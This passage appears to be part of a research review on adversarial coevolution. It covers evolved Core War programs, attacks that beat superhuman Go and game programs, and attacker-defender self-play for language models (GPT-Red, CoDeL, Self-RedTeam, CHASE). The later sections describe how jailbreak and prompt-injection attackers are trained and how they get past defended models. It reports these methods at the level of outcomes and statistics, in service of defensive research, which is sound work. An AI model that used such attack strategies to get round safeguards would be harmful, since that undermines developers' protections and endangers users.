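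Kumar and colleagues first evolved a specialist against each of 294 programs written by people, with 1,000 search steps per opponent. Together, the specialists beat 89.1% of the human programs and beat or tied 96.3%. The human programs couldn't adapt, so this result shows how vulnerable a frozen system is to an opponent that can practise against it at length. On average, a single specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of the human programs, which suggests that most of what each specialist gained was specific to one opponent.

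In each of the main experiment's many rounds, the researchers evolved a new champion to fight the earlier champions, all in the same memory. They ran the experiment 96 times from different starting programs and varied how many past champions each new one had to face. They tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human programs. The share that a champion beat or tied, which the paper calls its generality, rose on average over the rounds. One of the better champions beat or tied 84.5% of the human programs.

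This comes close to a test of global progress because the champions had evolved mainly against each other, not against the human programs in the test. Simione and Nolfi had found no such long-term progress in earlier experiments. The programs in Core War did make gains, but these slowed over time.

The champions from the 96 runs also became more alike in how well they did against each human program, while their code remained as varied. This convergence was weak, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many runs. Change within each run was bound to slow somewhat, because each new opponent alters the task less as the list of opponents grows, but that doesn't explain why separate runs became more similar. If competing companies' monitors converged in the same way, a company could lose its advantage without anyone copying it, and an attack that beat one monitor would be more likely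 to beat the others.

Training each new champion against up to ten predecessors, instead of only the latest one, also reduced three-way cycles by 77% across all runs.

The experiment in *Digital Red Queen* never updated older champions, so a beaten program could not adapt. It therefore measures how broad a program's skill becomes, but not how long a lead lasts when both sides adapt. Sakana AI's summary of the paper suggests simultaneous coevolution for future work.

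### Whether early winners keep winning

In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) let both sides adapt. They ran 1,680 tournaments, each between two of eight language models in one of six programming games, including Core War and poker. In each of 15 rounds, both models revised their programs, which then played each other, usually about 1,000 times. The models received detailed logs of the results but couldn't see each other's code, and they remembered only what they had written in their own files.

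The winner of one round usually won the next. In two-player Core War, the winner changed from one round to the next only 18.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the players were equally matched. In tournaments with six models, the winner changed more often, 48.4% of the time, but still less than the 83% expected from six equally matched players.

Losing models rarely recovered. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top-ranked model, won 71% of its rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss. After five losses in a row, it won less than 15% of the time, and every other model won less than 10%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models were bad at reconsidering a failed strategy.

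But a model that had just lost was more likely to be facing a strong opponent or playing a game it was bad at. If a model won 95% of rounds in 70% of its tournaments and 15% of rounds in the rest, it would win 71% overall but only about 25% of rounds after a loss, even if one round had no effect on the next. The low recovery rates could therefore come from lasting differences in skill. To separate the two explanations, researchers could restart the same match-up many times and check whether the winner of the first round varied, and whether that winner tended to win the later rounds.

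Other results do suggest that the models adapted poorly. For every model except Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than 65% of rounds included changes with no basis in the logs or the model's own tests. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked its changes in most rounds. Some leads in CodeClash may therefore have lasted because the losing models didn't use the information they had, whereas in disengagement that information doesn't exist.

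Access to the opponent's code made little difference to the rankings. In a separate set of tournaments among three models, each model could read its opponent's code from the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 99.3% of rounds, yet its win rate fell by 1.8 percentage points. GPT-5 did so in only 12.8% of rounds, and its win rate rose by 7.8 points. Reading an opponent's code evidently didn't help much unless the model could turn what it learned into a working counter-move.

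Some leads shifted during a tournament. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to gain ground in later rounds and GPT-5 tended to lose it, so a one-round test would have underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 and overestimated GPT-5. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may learn more from the same logs. That would shorten leads if the losers benefited most, but a leader that also learned more could stay ahead.

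In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, the language model also rewrote the programs for both sides of a chase between a fast pursuer that turned slowly and a slower but more agile evader. Each method produced 250 programs per side, and the best ones matched or beat strong human-designed strategies. The researchers ranked the programs in tournaments after the search ended, which shows how good the programs became but not whether an early lead lasted.

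The Gandalf experiment gives a better idea of how quickly a defender can recover. Dharna and colleagues took 18 attackers that had beaten the first six levels and had the language model write new defences against them. The defences also had to answer harmless questions correctly, so they couldn't win by refusing everything. Within ten attempts, even without feedback on its results, the model had produced defences that stopped all 18 attackers. Dharna and colleagues infer that automated self-play would probably fix weaknesses as soon as it found them. However, the attackers in this test couldn't adapt, and ones that could might have got past the new defences too.

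## Superhuman game players against opponents trained to beat them

Games are a cleaner test of adaptation than markets or newly evolved programs, because years of play against people and rival programs have shown how strong the leading systems are. In Go, a program far stronger than any human lost to programs trained to beat it, even though amateurs can beat those programs, and it kept losing to new attackers after repairs. Leading poker and chess programs stayed ahead for longer, but their opponents had less chance to practise against them or weren't trained specifically to beat them.

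### How a weak player beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. Raising the amount of search per move, counted in "visits", makes KataGo stronger. At 4,096 visits it plays much better than the best humans.

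The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. KataGo stayed frozen while the attacker trained against it. To avoid disengagement, Wang and colleagues started the attacker against an early version of KataGo with no search. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved it to a later version or gave KataGo more search. They could do this because KataGo's developers publish its whole training history.

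The first attack, trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After KataGo was repaired with a simple hard-coded rule, the same attack lost all 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the repaired version. It learned to exploit KataGo's errors in evaluating large ring-shaped groups of stones, and won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

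KataGo's results improved only slowly with more search. At ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

Training this attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100, a data-centre chip. Wang and colleagues estimate that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A later study by mostly the same team uses a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the share to 10%.

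A Go expert on the team learned the approach by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players used the same class of attack against several other leading programs.

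### Average skill and worst-case skill

A system's average-case skill is how well it does against the opponents it usually meets, while its worst-case skill is how well it does against the opponent best suited to beating it. KataGo's average-case skill is superhuman, but its worst-case skill was so poor that it lost to a program amateurs beat easily.

By the Elo formula, a 97.3% win rate would put the attacker about 620 points above KataGo. That number means little here because the three kinds of player form a cycle, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. If two players take each colour equally often, perfect play wins at least half the games, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. So even if cycles narrow towards the top of a game, as the spinning-top claim holds, a strong player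 has little protection against an opponent trained to beat it.

KataGo's win estimates also gave little warning that it was losing. For most of a typical game it put its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the attacker captured the ring. A defender with such a blind spot can't use its own confidence to decide when to ask for help.

Self-play may fail to remove these blind spots because both sides share them. If neither copy of KataGo can exploit a ring, such positions seldom arise in training, and the network rarely loses games by misjudging them.

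Similar attacks have worked on programs other than KataGo, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. They cite Timbers and colleagues, whose attack beat a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go and chess program, in 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 visits. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports the same kind of weakness in ByteRL, a program that plays the card game Legends of Code and Magic. An attacker trained against a frozen version of ByteRL reached a peak win rate of 97.0% and settled at 90.1%, close to the 90.4% of an earlier study. All the games used a fixed pool of 32 decks, so the attacker may have learned weaknesses specific to them.

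### Three attempts to repair Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it against the attack by starting a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even with the network limited to 32 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested whether this defence and two others would stop attackers that could adapt to them.

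For KataGo's own repair, the teams resumed training from earlier attackers instead of starting afresh:

| KataGo network | Time spent training on the weakness | Attack training added (V100 days) | New attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 | 75% |

The third column is each attacker's total training compute minus that of the attacker it started from. Breaking the repair did not take more compute as KataGo trained for longer. The attack on the May 2024 network took 293 V100 days, or about three days on 100 chips if the work divides perfectly. KataGo had used about 8,000 V100 days of training since December. The attackers followed different training schedules, so the fall in compute may reflect better attack methods as well as a weak defence. All three win rates were below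 the 97% achieved before the repair.

Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker from an earlier starting point, to encourage it to look for a different weakness. It found one that didn't involve rings and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it did worse when KataGo searched more.

The second defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. A new attacker then trained against the improved defender. With a modest amount of search, the final defender lost a low single-digit percentage of its games against attackers from earlier rounds.

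The last round's attacker, which trained against the final defender using 26% of the defender's compute, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. A separate attacker that had never trained against the intermediate defenders won 81% at 512 visits, using 5% of the defender's compute. In Simione and Nolfi's terms for coevolution, the defender had made historical progress (it improved against past opponents) without global progress (improvement against opponents in general).

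The arms race gave the defender some protection. The final attacker won 81% of its games against the defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The original attacker had won 97% against the unrepaired KataGo at 4,096 visits. But the defender became weaker at ordinary Go. It lost 66% of its games to the unrepaired KataGo at 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 Elo points.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might fail to recognise a large ring, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. They trained the transformer from scratch until it played at about the level of top humans at 32,768 visits.

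Without further training, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the defender at 512 visits. After training against it, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The attacker's total compute was 4.7 times the defender's, but most of that went into the original attack on KataGo. The extra training used about three-quarters as much compute as the defender. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines the two designs. Tseng and colleagues describe this network as more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

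### Why the repairs did not generalise

Most of the successful new attacks still relied on rings but varied the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside it. A person can stop all of them the same way, by capturing the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. The defended networks seem to have learned to handle particular variants but not this general strategy. There are far too many variants to cover one at a time, and ordinary self-play produces few of them.

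The repair also takes time to reach the positions where it is needed. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, who posts as lightvector, explained that the network first improved on positions a few moves before the final capture. That knowledge would take several more networks to spread back to earlier positions, where KataGo still has time to avoid the trap. Until then, an attacker can win by making the loss inevitable while the capture is still many moves away.

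In the nine-round arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them. A defender could therefore gain more from finding new attacks faster than from training more on old ones, and Tseng and colleagues recommend working on faster ways to find them. They think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully.

### Where matters stand in Go

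The May 2024 network is the newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked, so their results don't show how well current versions would resist a new attacker. KataGo lost in a different way in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points at the start. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reports that Shin won the last game by 11.5 points after a heavy defeat in the first.

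Shin seems to have won by playing good Go, not by using the ring attack, but he did benefit from studying his opponent. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in an interview in *go lives* that Shin filled a corner in the second game with a long, complicated sequence whose correct replies he had memorised from KataGo. This simplified the board and helped him protect his starting lead.

The conditions also favoured him. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours per game plus extra time for each move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. Morse adds that the organisers turned down some of the features that make KataGo aggressive in handicap games. He estimates that professionals win about 10% of casual two-stone games against FineArt, another leading program. At that rate, a player would win at least two games out of three only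 about 3% of the time, so either Shin's play or the conditions probably raised his chance of winning each game above 10%.

KataGo still gave its opponent a large head start, and nothing in the match suggests that people have caught up in even games. It has kept its lead in average-case skill for years while remaining vulnerable to trained attackers.

### Libratus repaired itself overnight

Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played four leading professionals in January 2017. Over 20 days and 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, it won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, a large margin in professional poker.

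Before the match, Libratus computed an approximate equilibrium for a simplified version of the game, rather than learning a style that happened to beat people. An approximate equilibrium is a strategy that no opponent can beat by much on average. Libratus found it by gradually reducing its regret at every decision, meaning how much better it could have done by choosing differently. During play, it worked out the later stages of each hand in more detail.

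The simplified game left out most of the possible bet sizes, which created weaknesses in the early betting rounds. The professionals looked for these weaknesses by trying unusual bets and comparing notes between sessions. Each night, Libratus identified the most important gaps their bets had revealed and computed better replies, so a weakness found one day could be gone the next. These repairs moved its strategy closer to equilibrium. Libratus did not exploit the professionals' habits, which might have opened new weaknesses in its own play.

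The professionals could learn only from the hands they played, and couldn't run millions of practice games against a copy of Libratus. Lisý and Bowling's attacker had full access to its targets' strategies, and its winning margin per hand was more than 20 times Libratus's margin against the professionals. The match does not show how Libratus would have done against an attacker with that access.

### Stockfish kept winning by changing

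The chess program Stockfish has held its lead for longer, while its rivals kept improving. In the Top Chess Engine Championship, it lost the season finals of May 2019 and April 2020 to Leela Chess Zero, which had learned by playing against itself. Stockfish regained the title in July 2020 and then won every season final into 2025. Leela still won some shorter events, including the championship's Cup 11 in 2023.

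The margins were often small. Stockfish won the July 2020 final by 53.5 points to 46.5, which corresponds to a lead of about 24 Elo points. A small advantage can be enough to win the title repeatedly in 100-game finals.

Stockfish's developers update it continually. Volunteers' computers play thousands of games between the current version and one with a proposed change, and the developers normally keep the change only if it passes the test. They have also borrowed from rival programs, which helped Stockfish keep its lead. In August 2020, they added a small neural network of a kind first used in programs for shogi, or Japanese chess, and they later trained such networks on data from Leela.

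Anyone can download Stockfish and practise against it, as with KataGo. But the programs in the championship are built to play well against everyone, and their developers gain little from training one that beats Stockfish and loses to the rest. Stockfish's titles are therefore good evidence of lasting average-case skill, but not of how well it would do against an attacker with a tenth of its compute.

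### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against a fixed version of it for several days, and it won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%).

OpenAI Five's 42 losses were to 29 teams, so 13 of them were to teams that had already beaten it. One team reportedly won ten games in a row. If every team had a 0.6% chance of winning each game, such a run would have been practically impossible. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), concluded that within days, players below champion level had found strategies that reliably beat it.

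The strongest teams would have won more often than average anyway, so not every repeated win shows that a team had found a weakness. Still, a system's overall win rate can stay very high while a few opponents learn to beat it, because most of its games are against people who haven't. If those few had published a reliable method and the system had stayed frozen, its win rate could have fallen quickly.

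### What separates the cases

| System | How its strategy relates to the guaranteed one | Opponents' access for practice | Speed of repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | Self-play, no guarantee | Unlimited games against copies | Months | New attackers kept winning |
| Libratus | Approximate equilibrium of a simplified game | 120,000 hands shared by four people | Overnight | Won the match |
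| Stockfish | Deep search, no guarantee | Unlimited, but rivals trained for general strength | Continual | Kept its title |
| OpenAI Five | Self-play, no guarantee | Several days of public games | None | Won 99.4%, but some teams won repeatedly |

Libratus had the best position on all three counts, so we can't tell from its success which mattered most. Comparing Stockfish with KataGo is more informative about access. Anyone can access both, so access alone doesn't end a lead. Access threatens a lead when someone uses it to train an opponent to beat one particular system, regardless of how that opponent does against others.

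How quickly a weakness can be repaired also depends on what the repair covers. Libratus could compute a reply to each missing bet size, and the professionals found new gaps slowly. KataGo's developers added examples of rings to its training data, but attackers could produce another variant faster than the network learned the general rule. Updating KataGo every night with the same kind of examples might have stopped each attack sooner but left the underlying weakness in place.

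A strategy closer to equilibrium would have fewer weaknesses for attackers to find, but Go is too large for the method behind Libratus. Tseng and colleagues point to DeepNash, which approximated an equilibrium in Stratego, a board game with a far larger game tree than Go. They also suggest updating the defender while attackers are still practising against it. An attacker would then have to find and exploit a weakness before the next update, as the professionals had to against Libratus.

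## Language models trained as attackers and defenders

Tseng and colleagues suggested updating a Go program while its attackers were still practising against it. Developers now train language models similarly, with an attacker and a defender that train against each other. A defender that keeps training can reduce attack success to a few per cent, but one that stops can lose more than half of its protection. It is less clear how much of the defender's improvement would hold against an unfamiliar attacker, because studies often test defenders on attacks related to those they trained on.

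Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. A red team may try a jailbreak, which gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse, or a prompt injection, which gets a model to follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. The attacker can type these instructions into the conversation (direct injection) or plant them in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, where the user may never see them (indirect injection).

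### How joint training works

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, set out the loop that OpenAI uses:

1. The training system picks a task and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It picks one piece of outside content that the attacker may alter, and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender leak private data.
3. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender, then submits one.
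4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, which earn nothing.
5. The defender carries out the task with the attack in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

If the defender earned its reward just for resisting, it could do well by refusing everything.

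Other teams update the attacker and defender on different schedules. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains one model for a few steps while the other stays frozen, then swaps them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has a single model play both roles, so each update changes the attacker and defender together.

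Several of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attack with others aimed at the same goal. Suppose the attacker writes 16 attacks for one goal, and each earns a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The weight of an attack in training is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 4 of the 16 attacks work, each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the update makes attacks like the successful ones more likely. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing. The same disengagement stalls simulated arms races. When each attack has a 10% chance of working, 81% of groups of 16 contain at least one success, compared with only 15% when the chance is 1%.

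Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominates if both models start untrained, because rejecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first. OpenAI's attacker also learns more than whether an attack succeeded. It can sometimes see everything the defender did after an attack, and often how probable each piece of the defender's output was, which can help it tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

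### Freezing each side in turn

Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, ran the same contest with both sides adapting, then with each side frozen. Their system, CoDeL, trains a small defender to resist indirect prompt injection. The attacker, GLM-5.2, is a larger model whose weights never change. It adapts through a search that records which attacks worked and how long the defender took to stray from its task. In each round, the search produces 15 attacks per task, and the defender trains on the ones that succeed.

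The contests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging:

| Who could adapt | Attack success at the start | Attack success later |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 29.4% | 3.2% in the tenth round |
| Defender only | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, then 0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

When both sides adapted, the attacker's advantage lasted about three times as long as when the attacker was frozen, but the defender still improved faster. Attack success fell about ninefold in both cases. If the decline was steady, attack success halved about every three rounds with an adapting attacker and about every round with a frozen one.

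On AgentDojo's separate test set, 9.7% of attacks succeeded against the defender trained on frozen attacks, compared with 4.2% against the defender whose attacker had kept adapting. The first defender had looked better by the end of training, when none of the frozen attacks still worked against it, but it had partly learned to recognise those particular attacks.

Yang and colleagues showed how fragile that kind of learning can be. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the agent misbehaved several steps later, but kept the goals, the target tools and the position of the planted text the same. The attacks' success rate rose from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard and from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign, both published defences.

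The frozen defender resisted 73% of attacks at first but 34% by the end, which shows how quickly a system that isn't updated can lose its protection. When the researchers stopped rewarding the search for attacks that the defender was slow to notice, and rewarded only success, attack success levelled off at about 51%. The rate of decline therefore depended on how the attacker searched as well as on the defender.

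The attacker-only contest began at about the same success rate as the first round in which both sides adapted, so it seems to have used an early defender. A fourth contest, in which the attacker kept searching against the finished defender, would show more directly how long the trained defender's lead lasts. CoDeL also stops training early if attack success stays below 5% for five rounds, although continuing could show whether the attacker can recover.

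### A guarantee that training may not reach

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for training both sides. They treat red teaming as a zero-sum game in which a judge model scores each response. A harmful response scores below zero, and a plain refusal scores zero. The defender can always refuse, so it can guarantee itself a score of at least zero.

At equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. If some prompt still drew a harmful response, the attacker could gain by switching to it, so every response at equilibrium is safe.

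This covers only what the judge classifies as harmful, and a defender that refuses every request would also satisfy it. Training may never reach the equilibrium, because two learners can cycle around it indefinitely. A single model that plays both sides could have the same blind spot in both roles, as seems to have happened in KataGo's self-play.

In practice, self-play in Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, helped the defender but left it far from the guarantee. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks, using a model with 14 billion parameters. Both methods also included training on ordinary conversation. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 74% of the time against the original model, 51% after training on fixed attacks and 37% after self-play. On Do-Anything-Now, a set of well-known jailbreaks, the two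 methods did equally well, with about 10% of attacks succeeding.

### GPT-Red and its many defenders

Most of these experiments used defenders with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The main exception is GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run for a language model. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against many defenders at once.

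In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. With many defenders, it had to find each one's particular weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen models, then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. These attacks didn't always work on the other models, so using several different models could limit the damage from any one newly found attack.

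However, an attacker's skill may transfer better than any particular attack does. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker against GPT-4.1 that could respond to the defender over several turns. It succeeded on 82% to 93% of goals against three other models it had not encountered in training.

In a smaller controlled run, Wallace and colleagues saved versions of the attacker and defender throughout training, then tested the attackers against defenders from different points in training. Later attackers were better at breaking nearly all defender versions, so a defender frozen at almost any point would have become easier to break. Attackers that trained against a frozen defender got better at beating that defender but worse at beating others.

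The defenders' resistance to direct injections also rose fairly steadily on separate tests, and self-play produced more robust defenders than training against frozen attackers did. The attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to stop the attacker's current approach, then recovered when the attacker found another.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In one held-out test, based on a public red-teaming competition, GPT-Red could query each model and refine its attacks. Its average success rate per attempt fell with each new model from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. An attacker who kept trying would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once.

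GPT-5.6 did less well on harder held-out attacks and scenarios, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of them, depending on the test. One test used the half of GPT-Red's attacks that had worked most often against another model, after GPT-5.6 had trained only on the weaker half. Errors in labelling and scoring may have lowered some of the figures, so even a perfect model might not have scored 100%.

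OpenAI controlled both sides of this contest. It trained GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5, then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the defender trained last. During the exercise, GPT-Red could test attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them, but it had learned its skills against older models. An outside attacker could spend months training against GPT-5.6 after its release.

Controlling both the attacker and the defender also gives the developer an advantage. OpenAI can find and fix a weakness before anyone outside the company has access to the model. It has used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training each new production model since GPT-5.2. Even if each model loses protection once it stops changing, OpenAI could keep its lead by repeating the process for every release, much as a trading firm replaces its strategies.

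The advantage lasts only while GPT-Red finds the attacks that outsiders would find. In one comparison, with GPT-5.1 as the target, it found many more successful attacks than human red-teamers had. But Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

### When the attacker stops exploring

A falling attack success rate can mean that the defender has become stronger or that the attacker has stopped trying new methods. Reinforcement learning encourages the latter because it favours methods that have already worked. Suppose an attacker uses two methods equally often, one of which works 60% of the time and the other 50%. If training multiplies each method's share by its success rate in every round, the first method will make up about 99% of attacks after 24 rounds. The second would still work half the time, but the defender would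 rarely face it.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this narrowing in three runs of joint training by how much attacks on the same goal differed from one another. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, this variation had fallen to 63%, 61% and 63% of its starting level, while attack success had risen.

A frozen defender might be expected to make this worse, since the attacker never has to change its methods. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this by comparing an attacker that faced a frozen defender with one that faced a learning defender:

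| Share of starting diversity left | After 12 attacker updates | After 24 attacker updates |
|---|---|---|
| Learning defender | 89% | 55% |
| Frozen defender | 50% | 52% |

Updating the defender delayed the narrowing by about six attacker updates but did not prevent it. In both cases, attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other attacks. Near the end, over 80% of the attacks on a learning defender began with the same four words. Those attacks worked 62% of the time and attacks with other openings still worked 52% of the time, so the attacker had largely stopped using methods that the defender could not reliably block.

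Narrowing doesn't necessarily mean an attacker is losing. At the end, Tava's attacker still succeeded in about 60% of its attempts against the learning defender. However, each defender update was small, so a defender that trained harder might have forced the attacker to try different attacks.

The study ran each condition only once. The two runs in the table used identical settings until the first defender update, yet their diversity already differed by 16 percentage points by then. Attacks also became longer during training, which accounts for part of the measured change. After Tava adjusted for length, the attacker with the learning defender kept 68% of its diversity instead of 55%.

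Self-RedTeam seems to have avoided much of the narrowing. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, a single tactic made up 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30%. But self-play without private reasoning before each move produced the least varied attacks of any setup tested.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that joint training made the attacks less varied. They tried two fixes that encourage a wider choice of words, but neither restored a diverse range of strategies. They suggest instead rewarding attacks that use a new strategy. Their defender remained weak against Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks, possibly because the attacker it trained with had rarely tried anything similar.

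CoDeL's search partly guards against this problem by giving extra priority to options it has seldom tried and moving away from attacks the defender has learned to stop. Even so, a 3.2% success rate means only that this search found few attacks that worked, and a new attacker that searches differently might find more.

### More successes from weaker attacks

Attack success can also rise while the attacks do less harm. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a jailbreak attacker and a defender in three rounds. In each round, they trained the attacker first, then the defender on the attacks that had worked.

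The CHASE attacker's raw success rate counts every response that isn't a refusal. StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1, also takes into account how specific and convincing the harmful answer is:

| Round | Raw attack success | Average StrongREJECT score | Average score per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 76% | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The last column is the average score divided by the success rate. By the third round, the attacker got past refusals one and a half times as often as in the first, but the average score had fallen by more than half. An evaluator who counted only refusals would conclude that the defender was losing.

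The attack's scores may have fallen partly because the defender became less capable. The defender's score on MT-Bench, a general conversation test, dropped from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10 after one round of training. A model that answers less well may also give less convincing harmful answers, which would lower the attack's score even if the model were no better at recognising attacks.

Markasserithodi and colleagues also tested each defender with five attack methods that it had not trained on. The average StrongREJECT score was 43% below the original model's after one round, 66% below after two and 76% below after three, a smaller drop each time. Apart from a translation attack that had scored low from the start, the defender improved least against PAIR, which revises its attack after each refusal. By the third round, PAIR's score had fallen by 63%, compared with 89% for AutoDAN, another automated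 method.

### What a stronger training attacker adds

If a defender learns mainly from the attacks that beat it, a better attacker should produce a better defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by training the same 7-billion-parameter defender against attackers with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The table shows attack success on four jailbreak benchmarks, and the last column shows how much results varied when they repeated their full training recipe three times.

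| Benchmark | Before training | With the 7B attacker | With the 14B attacker | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% | 1.2 points |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% | 5.4 points |
| Do-Anything-Now | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% | 5.8 points |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.6 points |

The larger attacker produced the more robust defender on every benchmark, but the differences on Do-Anything-Now and WildGuardTest are well within the normal variation between runs. The difference is about 2 times the typical chance difference between two single runs on HarmBench and about 1.4 times on WildJailbreak.

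The result was similar when the researchers weakened the attacker by skipping its initial training. Average attack success against the finished defender rose on all four benchmarks, although the runs varied a lot.

A strong training partner needs more than a willingness to attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested models whose developers or users had removed their safety training. These models mostly performed poorly as attackers against GPT-4.1, and the best succeeded about half the time. A 14-billion-parameter attacker that had practised against GPT-4.1 succeeded about 90% of the time.

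### Defenders against unfamiliar attackers

CoDeL's own test of delayed attacks shows why a defender should be tested against opponents from outside its training. Yang and colleagues built the test from attacks that their search had found against the frozen defender. The finished defender had never seen those attacks, but it had trained against the same kind of search using the same model. The low attack success rate on this test may therefore partly reflect the defender's familiarity with the attacker.

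CoDeL was also tested against two outside suites, AutoDojo and ASPI, which adapt their attacks to the defence. Their attacks succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% for CoDeL's own attacker in the tenth round. The tests differ in other ways too, so not all of the gap comes from unfamiliarity. CoDeL still did better than the three other defences in the comparison. The best of those, Meta-SecAlign, let through 18.9% of AutoDojo's attacks and 17.5% of ASPI's.

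Outside attackers had more success against Self-RedTeam. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns with help from a larger model, succeeded 76% of the time against the original 14-billion-parameter model and 66% after self-play. Against the 7-billion-parameter version, its success rate fell from 88% to 80%. Self-play had a larger relative effect on PAIR, cutting its success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model by about half, from 21.8% to 10.8%.

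CHASE includes a test of how training a defender on one family of attacks affects its performance against others. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a second defender by the same method, but on attacks from PAIR. On one set of harmful requests, PAIR's StrongREJECT score fell from 0.63 to 0.08, while the score for a persuasion-based method stayed at about 0.47. Testing with PAIR alone would have made this defender look nearly secure.

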